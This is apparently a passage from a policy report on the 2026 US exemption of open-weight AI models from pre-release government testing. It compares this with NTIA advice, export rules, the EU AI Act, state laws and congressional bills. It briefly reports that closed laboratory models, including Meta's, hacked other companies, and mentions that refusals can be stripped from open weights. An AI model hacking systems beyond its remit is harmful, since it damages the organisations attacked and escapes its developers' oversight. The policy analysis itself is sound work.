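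Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, hacking and biological weapons. They thought the marginal risk was low in some cases, such as using models to find software flaws automatically, where society had experience with earlier tools. In most cases they found that past studies hadn't measured the marginal risk, so their findings don't show that open models are safe. They also warned that the risk would change as models and defences did.

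Since then, models have gone from apprentice-level hacking tasks to completing a simulated attack on a whole company network, so the low estimate for hacking needs checking again. Choosing a baseline has also become harder. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's code, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in July 2026, eight points more than the older GLM-5.2, so it added eight points to what open models already in circulation could do. Kapoor and colleagues propose comparing a new model with a world that has no open models. By that standard, Kimi K3 added everything an attacker could do with it but not with ordinary hacking tools or a closed model whose safeguards were on. That amount is presumably much larger, but it is also much harder to measure.

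The choice matters because, as OpenAI's researchers warned in their gpt-oss study, a series of small additions can become a large one.

Antirez makes a simpler version of the argument. He says developers release open models after testing them, and after similarly capable closed models have been available as a service for some time, so he thinks open weights are the mildest of AI's risks. He is right about the timing for now, since open models lag closed ones by several months. But customers of the closed service had to get past its filters and could lose their accounts, so they didn't have the same access that open weights give.

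The marginal-risk argument is a good one against restricting open models as a class. If two models would give a criminal the same help, banning one achieves very little. But the argument doesn't support leaving open models untested, because its fourth step requires evidence that an analyst can get only by testing the new model beside the existing ones.

### The mistake that nobody can undo

Even supporters of open-weight releases accept that a developer can't recall weights once they are published. The industry letter concedes that the developer no longer controls them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

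Suppose one developer releases a closed model and another releases an open model, both with the same unnoticed fault. Each model gives criminals good help with one kind of attack on small water utilities, and the attacks it assists cause $1 million of damage a week. Somebody notices the fault after three weeks. The closed model's developer blocks the requests that day, which limits the damage to $3 million. Criminals can keep using copies of the open model until the utilities fix the weakness, 60 weeks after release, by which time the damage is $60 million. If a month of testing has an even chance of finding the fault before release, it prevents an average of $1.5 million of damage for the closed model and $30 million for the open one.

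The example slightly understates the risk from closed models, since real filters sometimes fail and thieves may find a new workaround. Damage from the open model would also probably decline as some utilities finished their repairs early. But those corrections would have to be enormous to reverse the result. If the government could test only one of two equally capable models before release, it should usually test the open-weight one.

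A fair reply is that the benefits of an open release are permanent as well. When the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June, businesses that had done nothing wrong lost it for 18 days. Nobody could have switched off an open model running on those businesses' own machines. Willison, an independent developer, reads the industry letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open models, and thinks the worry about such limits was reasonable after the Fable 5 shutdown.

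That is a good reason to want open models to exist, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing them before release, because a model that passes will be just as permanent. Irreversibility supports restricting a model only if it tests badly, and even then officials would have to show that its dangers outweighed decades of possible use by everyone else.

### A test that goes out of date

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, gives perhaps the most direct defence of the exemption in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that a closed model is a definite product that evaluators can examine, whereas an open model soon has thousands of variants. In his view, a federal test of the original open model could be obsolete within days and would still give users "a misleading government-approved glow".

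He is right about an ordinary test of the model as published. But before release, evaluators can strip out the refusals and retrain the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to measure what modified versions are likely to be able to do. The results would also go out of date, but over months or years instead of days. His objection is therefore to giving open and closed models the same test. There is a real risk that people will take testing as government approval, which officials could reduce by publishing what they tested and never calling a model safe.

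Oktenli would rather test the systems people run, with their tools, permissions and network access. He writes that a model in a repository "has possibilities", whereas an agent connected to live networks can act. This is sensible advice for a bank installing an AI agent, but it doesn't address criminals, who won't submit their systems for testing. The last chance to examine a model with its developer's cooperation and still prevent its spread is before the developer uploads it.

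He concludes that "capability should trigger scrutiny". An exemption for any model with public weights contradicts this, because it lets a capable model avoid scrutiny based on how the developer releases it. As a partial solution, he proposes that open-weight developers publish evaluations that others can repeat, along with fingerprints of their files. That would be useful even if the government also ran tests.

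### Can small developers afford a review?

Oktenli also argues that review would favour the largest companies, which can absorb months of legal and compliance costs. A university laboratory or a start-up with a dozen engineers can't spare people to answer officials' questions, and a month without revenue might use up a tenth of its remaining money.

Most small developers would be unaffected because their models would be well below the threshold. Amodei says he would exempt their less capable models entirely. Meta, however, is not a small developer. Its Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October, has 816 billion weights, and the company already applies its own release criteria to its models, as Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reported.

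The threshold could unfairly catch small teams that modify open-weight models. Five people might spend $200,000 training a published Chinese model on hacking exercises and push it over the threshold. They might not know they had done so, and they would have no lawyer to ask. The government still has good reason to test such a model, so it should keep the team's costs low by running the tests on its own computers.

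Government testing should be less of a burden for open-weight developers in one respect. Much of the burden on a closed developer is the risk that a rival or a spy will steal the weights from a government computer. A developer that plans to publish its weights a month later has far less to lose from a leak, although a leak would still matter if the evaluators were about to find a problem with the model.

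Zuckerberg suggests another way to save time. Laboratories would give the government checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, and lend it engineers to repair critical systems. Officials would learn of a new ability early, and nobody would have to hold back the finished model. This is especially useful for open weights, because a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data only before or during training. But a checkpoint could miss a hacking skill that the model gains in the last weeks of training, and nobody could correct a wrong guess after the weights were uploaded. Officials also reportedly prefer models that are nearly ready for release.

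### Are closed laboratories the bigger danger?

Several defenders of open models argue that the greater danger comes from closed models held inside laboratories. The incidents of summer 2026 involved closed models that were still in laboratories or official tests. In antirez's view, the first serious AI accident is likely to happen inside a frontier laboratory, and the most dangerous release is a leak, since one employee with access and bad intentions could steal a closed model that was never meant for the public. Zuckerberg argues that the most dangerous path is for a laboratory to train a powerful model and keep it for itself, because no other system could check it.

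These are good arguments for more scrutiny of closed laboratories, but they don't show that open models need less. The contrast between the two kinds of company is also partly false, because every open-weight model spends its first months as a private file inside a laboratory. Meta's own models were among those that had hacked other companies, according to Fortune (2026). In the same report, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, asked why Meta thought it could control something far more capable. Zuckerberg's doctrine is also less persuasive because Meta hasn't published Muse Wonder.

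### Two models with the same ability

The arguments so far are mostly about bans and testing in general. The August exemption raises a narrower problem, because the government has already decided to offer tests and is leaving some models out.

Testing is meant to help officials learn what attackers will soon be able to do. If a closed model and an open model can both break into hospital networks, but only the closed one is tested, officials have examined the model with filters and account checks and ignored the one that any criminal can download, which is the one an attacker would choose. Mishcon de Reya concludes that regulation should be based on capability, risk and enforceable controls, not openness alone.

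A defender of the exemption can answer that open models don't need their own test, because testing closed models already shows officials what open ones will be able to do months later.

That works only if an open model has the same abilities as an earlier closed model, which may not be the case. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, and a developer that trained hard on one kind of attack could match the best closed models at it while trailing them elsewhere. Testing a closed model also can't establish when an ability will become available to everyone. A utility that has put off an expensive repair would want to know whether it had four weeks left to make it or six months.

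### What the exemption rewards

A rule that covers closed models but exempts open ones gives developers an incentive to publish their weights. The strength of that incentive depends on what they would lose by publishing.

Suppose a model would earn $100 million a month from paying customers and be obsolete eight months from now. A review that delayed its launch by a month would cost the developer $100 million. If the developer published the weights to avoid the review, other companies could host the model too. If they took 40 percent of its business, the developer would lose $320 million. It would do better to accept the delay, and better still to decline the voluntary test. If a future law required a four-month review, the delay would cost $400 million, and publishing the weights would be less expensive than waiting.

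The present exemption is unlikely to push OpenAI or Anthropic into releasing the weights of their best models. This is consistent with Wang's explanation that Meta kept its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. The exemption, then two months old, evidently did not change the company's decision.

The exemption's effect on a company that already plans to publish its model's weights is more worrying. Offering the model as a service for a few weeks first is safer, but the model may then count as closed and fall under the framework, while a model released directly for download stays exempt. In that case, the exemption would encourage the riskier approach. The government could remove this incentive without changing anything else by counting a model as open only if the developer had offered evaluators the same access before publication.

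### The cost that rivals escape

Suppose Anthropic and an open-weight developer finish equally good models on the same day. Anthropic gives officials a month with its model, sends staff to help them and lets them comment on its first customers. The other company releases its weights immediately and gets a four-week head start in the market. Anthropic can fairly say that the government has given its competitor an advantage.

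The cost to closed developers is the weakest public safety argument for equal treatment. These developers chose to keep their weights and earn a great deal by doing so, and a cost to Anthropic's shareholders doesn't make a hospital less secure. Companies inside the framework also benefit from knowing its rules, and the officials who clear trusted partners listen to them. The month of government testing may cost them nothing if it overlaps with their own final testing.

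This matters more because the scheme is voluntary. A company will keep participating only while it thinks it isn't losing much by doing so. If open rivals began to win customers during those four weeks, a closed developer would have good reason to shorten the government's access or end it, and officials would lose the tests they have now.

### Including open models in the offer

Extending the existing offer of voluntary testing to open-weight models would not ban any release or require any developer to wait, so most of the objections to restriction would not apply. Defenders would still get their models, and developers could refuse testing if they worried about Chinese competition or regarded uploading a model as speech.

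They disappear only to the extent that the offer is really voluntary, and the risk that it isn't is the best remaining argument for the exemption. Officials pressed Meta to accept reviews in June and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. An open-weight developer that agreed to testing might then be asked to delay its release, and later not to publish at all. Holding back a closed model means a smaller launch, but holding back an open-weight model could mean not releasing the weights at all. A small company would be in a poor position to argue. Leaving open models out of the framework prevents officials from using it to apply this kind of pressure, though the Commerce Department could still use export controls.

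Officials could address most of these concerns by promising in writing to return their findings within 30 days and to make no request about publication without giving reasons that the developer could answer. They could make the same promise to closed developers, who have needed it more often.

The government would probably have few takers. Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer, which leaves Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI as the likely candidates.

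Muse Spark Open shows what such an offer might add, and one thing it would miss. Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and said the model met the company's own release criteria. Mint's account of the launch mentions no government test, though the Commerce Department's centre may have run one without announcing it. In its safety report on the original Muse Spark, a closed model, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological abilities would probably have put it in the company's "high risk" category before safeguards. Those safeguards included refusals, which users can remove from an open model. Meta may have dealt with the underlying knowledge in some other way in Muse Spark Open, which is a later model, and an outside test would be the obvious way to find out. Because the June order's threshold covers only hacking, the Commerce Department's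 centre would have to run that test, even if the framework included open weights.

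## How do other laws and proposals treat open-weight models?

Under the August framework, as reported, publishing a model's weights is enough to exempt it from testing. European law instead exempts open models from some paperwork, unless they are among the most powerful. California and New York treat open and closed models alike. A short-lived American export rule controlled closed weights, but only for models that took more training than any model already available to download.

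### The 2024 advice to watch and wait

President Biden asked for advice before making any rule about open weights. Section 4.6 of his *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on powerful models with "widely available" weights. The order's definition of a powerful model included any that could substantially help a non-expert make a weapon, or that someone could easily modify to do so, even if the developer had added safeguards such as training it to refuse.

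The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecoms and internet policy, received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider acting if a model crossed one. In its public summary, NTIA (2024) recommended no restrictions on the open models then available.

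NTIA wanted officials to keep measuring the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. A restriction works best before the open model appears, so the runway is how long officials have to decide. The British institute calls the same gap "preparation time", though it was thinking of network defenders rather than lawmakers.

An appendix shows how a threshold might work for weapons. Officials would estimate how much education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials that no law restricts, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the materials were already heavily regulated, the government would restrict models only once a hobbyist or an average person could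 succeed. The model restrictions would apply to both open-weight models and closed services.

NTIA offered this as an illustration, not a policy. It works poorly for hacking, because an attacker needs little besides a computer and there are no materials to control. Officials can act only on the models themselves and on the defences of the people under attack.

NTIA also acknowledged that, under its approach, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after somebody had released the dangerous model. Testing before release would help, and the agency suggested encouraging or, "if appropriate", compelling audits of both closed and open models.

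Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the advice had never been binding. The testing centre still did some of the monitoring when it assessed GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But nobody has published thresholds for open models, so it is unclear what result would have led the government to act.

### An export rule that followed the best open model

The Biden administration made one rule about weights, a week before it left office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of certain advanced closed models abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the rule because it feared that such models would support powerful cyberattacks and help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. These reasons were much like those behind the June 2026 order, though broader.

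Officials would normally approve exports to a list of favoured countries and refuse exports to all others, according to the National Law Review. The rule did not apply to published weights because American export regulations don't cover published software and technology.

It also exempted any closed model that had taken less computation to train than the most advanced open one, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *The Parting Blow*. Suppose the most advanced open model took 200 units of computation, and all the models in this example are above the rule's fixed minimum. An American company could export the weights of a closed model that took 150 units without a licence, but would need a licence for one that took 300. If somebody then published the weights of a model that took 400, the company could export both without a licence.

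A similar allowance covered companies that retrained an open model and kept the result private. They needed a licence only if the extra training used more than a quarter of the computation used for the most advanced open model, or more than a fixed amount if that was higher. In the example, a company could add up to 50 units without a licence, assuming the fixed amount was lower.

This limit rises with the best open model, whereas "state of the art" in the August framework presumably rises with the best model of any kind. The rule makes sense for an export control, since there is little point in stopping foreign buyers from getting a model no better than one they can download for free. It would work poorly for testing, because the most capable open model would always be exempt.

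As a side effect, the rule also let a company that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad publish them to the whole world. Few companies would give away their most valuable product for that reason, but the rule gave the government no power to stop one that did.

The rule had little practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but before then the bureau told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau also promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it. In June 2026, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that a Chinese open model could produce the same exploit, an argument close to the abandoned rule's reasoning.

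### Europe's exemption for weaker open models

The EU AI Act has an exemption for open-source models, but it excludes the most capable ones, which are roughly the models the American exemption affects. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. An exempt open-source developer only has to do the last two.

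The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", a category based mainly on training computation. Developers of these models have the same obligations whether the model is open or closed. Article 55 requires them to evaluate the model, including by simulating attempts to misuse it, reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

Europe relaxes its rules for small open-weight models but not for frontier ones. The US exemption benefits only frontier models, because small ones already fall below the hacking threshold.

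The two systems also define openness differently. The August framework's definition reportedly depends on whether people can download the weights. The European exemption also requires a licence that lets people use, change and share the model, and public information about how the developer built it and intends it to be used. GLM-5.2 came out under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence, which might not qualify if it restricts who can use the model or for what.

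European lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the EU AI Act that early notice to regulators is especially important for open-source models, because developers may find it harder to comply after release. They also expect developers to evaluate a model before first putting it on the market, but developers run or commission these tests themselves and don't have to wait for a regulator's approval.

The European Commission can run its own evaluation if it suspects a serious risk, and can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are effective over a closed service, but with an open model the Commission could do little more than fine the company and get the official download page taken down.

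The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the European market, wherever the company is based. Moonshot and Meta therefore have the same legal duties, but the Commission has more influence over Meta, which earns a lot of money in Europe, than over Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory that gives its weights away and has few European customers to lose.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits a downloadable model at least as well as a chat service. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it, including summaries of their risk assessment and of any outside evaluators' role.

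The law differs in one practical way for open-weight models. The framework must cover how the developer protects "unreleased" weights from theft, so an open-weight developer's duty to protect them ends when it releases them.

The law requires developers of both open and closed models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but this duty is less effective for open models. A company with a closed service can look for incidents in its own records, while Meta can report an incident involving a downloaded copy only if somebody tells it. The risk assessment before release is therefore the more valuable part of the law for open models.

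New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't exempt open weights either. The version legislators first passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have been a serious obstacle for open-weight developers, who would have had to judge every future modification in advance. Lawmakers later replaced it with a disclosure-based law much closer to California's.

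Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so a developer that finds a dangerous ability can still publish the weights. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, but the developer writes that framework and can make it easy to follow by promising little.

### Bills in Congress

The main bill on mandatory testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before release and give officials the weights, code and training data on request. Those that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

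The bill covers any release outside the developer's own custody, so open-weight models are not exempt. Developers would have to take part in testing before release, but they wouldn't need a good result. If officials found that an open model could break into hospital networks, the company could still publish it. The Energy Department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and any power to stop releases would presumably come at that stage.

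Hawley has also tried to keep Chinese AI out of the country. In July 2026, officials were considering measures that could have had much the same effect on Chinese open models. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* compared these measures to his earlier proposal. The think tank asked how a ban would affect an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved. These questions are hard because weights move between countries and companies. Instead of a ban, the think tank would have prosecutors pursue people who misuse models.

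American start-ups had made a commercial case against such a ban that month in a letter signed by the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies. They cited a survey in which nearly half the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The respondents came from Y Combinator's network, so the figure may not hold for American businesses in general.

A bipartisan draft released in early June 2026 would create a federal system for governing AI and temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Overriding the California and New York laws without replacing them would remove the main American rules that treat open and closed frontier models alike. Representative Ro Khanna's proposal for an AI regulatory agency would go further than any of these laws. It was one of the plans under discussion when Hedlin (2026) wrote about the September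 summit between Trump and Xi in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

Other legislators have concentrated on the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the department chose to create without a law requiring it. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the centre a basis in law, but that Congress ended without passing it. Such a law wouldn't require developers to submit models. It could still help with open weights, because the centre can test a published model without anyone's permission. The centre needs money, staff and the freedom to publish its results to do that work, all of which Congress could provide.

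### Outside assessors and clear criteria for partners

Mingyan Liu's plan for the Federation of American Scientists would keep the June order's voluntary structure. She wants federally funded research centres to assess the government's evaluation standards, and she wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency.

The criteria would depend on an organisation's function. A water utility or the maintainer of widely used software might qualify because of what it protects, even if it were not already a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic.

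Liu compares the division of work to FedRAMP, the programme under which federal agencies approve cloud services. In that programme, independent assessors examine a service and government officials decide whether to authorise it. Liu accepts that an extra step would take time and money but thinks both would be manageable.

Neither change would bring open-weight models into the tests, but the criteria could matter a lot to open-weight developers if officials ever extended the offer to them. Defenders who miss the partner stage for a closed model can still benefit from the developer's filters after release. The weeks before an open-weight model is uploaded are the only time when defenders can have it and criminals can't, so it is more important that the right organisations get it then.

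### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute complains instead that American companies publish too few good open-weight models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones. Chinese developers also tend to attach fewer conditions to the use of their models. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81 percent of the Chinese models had one of two permissive licences, compared with 29 percent of the American ones.

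The think tank's solution depends on a safe harbour that the leading laboratories have asked Congress for. It would exempt them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Without it, a court might decide that they were conspiring if several of them agreed to cut off the same customer or shared details of how they detect copying.

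In return, a laboratory would have to publish open-weight models regularly, each after it passed an independent risk evaluation. If a model failed, the laboratory couldn't use it to meet this commitment and would presumably have to fix it or offer a weaker one. A failed test has no such consequence under the June order.

The schedule could put pressure on the evaluator to pass a model. If a laboratory had to publish its weights by 1 June and the model failed in May, the laboratory would risk losing its legal protection, and businesses waiting for the model would be annoyed. Congress could reduce the pressure by letting a failed test extend the deadline, but a laboratory that did not want to publish might then welcome a failure. The evaluator would need to be independent of both the laboratory and the companies hoping to use the weights.

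The Manhattan Institute admits that the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that rivals could copy the laboratory's best work. This narrow range could disappear if Chinese developers published a model that could break into most company networks, because an American model good enough to compete with it might fail the evaluation for having the same ability.

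There is some evidence that openness and security are compatible, at least for honest users. In the American centre's 2025 tests, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority rather than leave open-weight development to China. Safer American models would protect the businesses that switched to them, but criminals could still choose the most dangerous model available.

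### Where export controls can still act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right "chokepoints", the stages where something has to pass through a place the government can control. Judging by the disputes of 2026, several stages might qualify.

The obvious time for the United States to intervene with an American open-weight model is before the developer uploads it, when the Commerce Department could send the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received. The United States has to act much earlier with a Chinese model. It can restrict the advanced chips that Chinese developers use for training, or try to stop them from distilling American models. In September the NSA and other agencies warned that Chinese firms were distilling American models on an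 "industrial" scale.

These measures might delay a Chinese open model, but they can't establish how dangerous it is, and they can also drive customers towards it. Within days of the Fable 5 suspension, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could download it and run it anywhere, according to Lawfare. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that the United States would hurt its own AI companies if it could cut off access overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

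A Just Security article opposed any controls on open models, arguing that people would get around them and that the United States would lose influence. It proposed instead judging each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release. That would require a test before release, which export law doesn't provide.

In October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the core technology of models that exceed certain sizes or rank among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Shivam reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could still use certain Chinese AI services through websites and apps without a licence, but transferring the underlying technology abroad could require one.

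If Chinese officials count an upload as a transfer, a Chinese company could freely sell foreigners access to a closed model but might need permission to publish its weights, which is almost the reverse of the August framework. The consultation ran until 15 November, and the draft leaves much to the final rules. If those rules covered weights, they could limit the spread of Chinese open models more than anything Washington has tried, although their purpose would be to keep valuable technology in China.

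### Two releases under each design

Suppose an American company and a Chinese one each plan to upload the weights of a model with leading hacking abilities. Both models meet every size threshold, both companies have enough revenue to count as large developers, and neither company offers its model as a service first.

| Design | American release | Chinese release | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
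| August framework, as reported | No test | No test | Nothing |
| NTIA's 2024 advice | Officials monitor the model, and could test it before release if the developer agreed or the government compelled an audit | Officials could test the weights after release | Officials consider restrictions or other protections |
| 2025 export rule (never enforced) | No test | No test | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | The developer tests before release; the Commission can test later | The same, if the company offers the model in Europe | The developer must reduce the risk; the Commission can order a withdrawal, but copies remain |
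| California and New York laws | The developer assesses the risk and publishes a summary by the release date | The same on paper, but hard to enforce | The developer follows its own published framework |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Energy Department tests before release | The same on paper, but hard to enforce | The developer can still publish if it took part |
| Federation of American Scientists' plan | No test unless officials also end the exemption | No test | Nothing |
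| Manhattan Institute's trade | Independent evaluators test before release, if the company uses the antitrust protection | No test | The weights don't count towards the schedule and stay private |
| American export controls | No test, but officials might demand a licence before the upload | No test; officials can restrict chips and access to American models | No result to act on |
| China's draft export controls | Not covered | No test reported, but the company may need a licence before the upload | Chinese officials could refuse the licence for other reasons |
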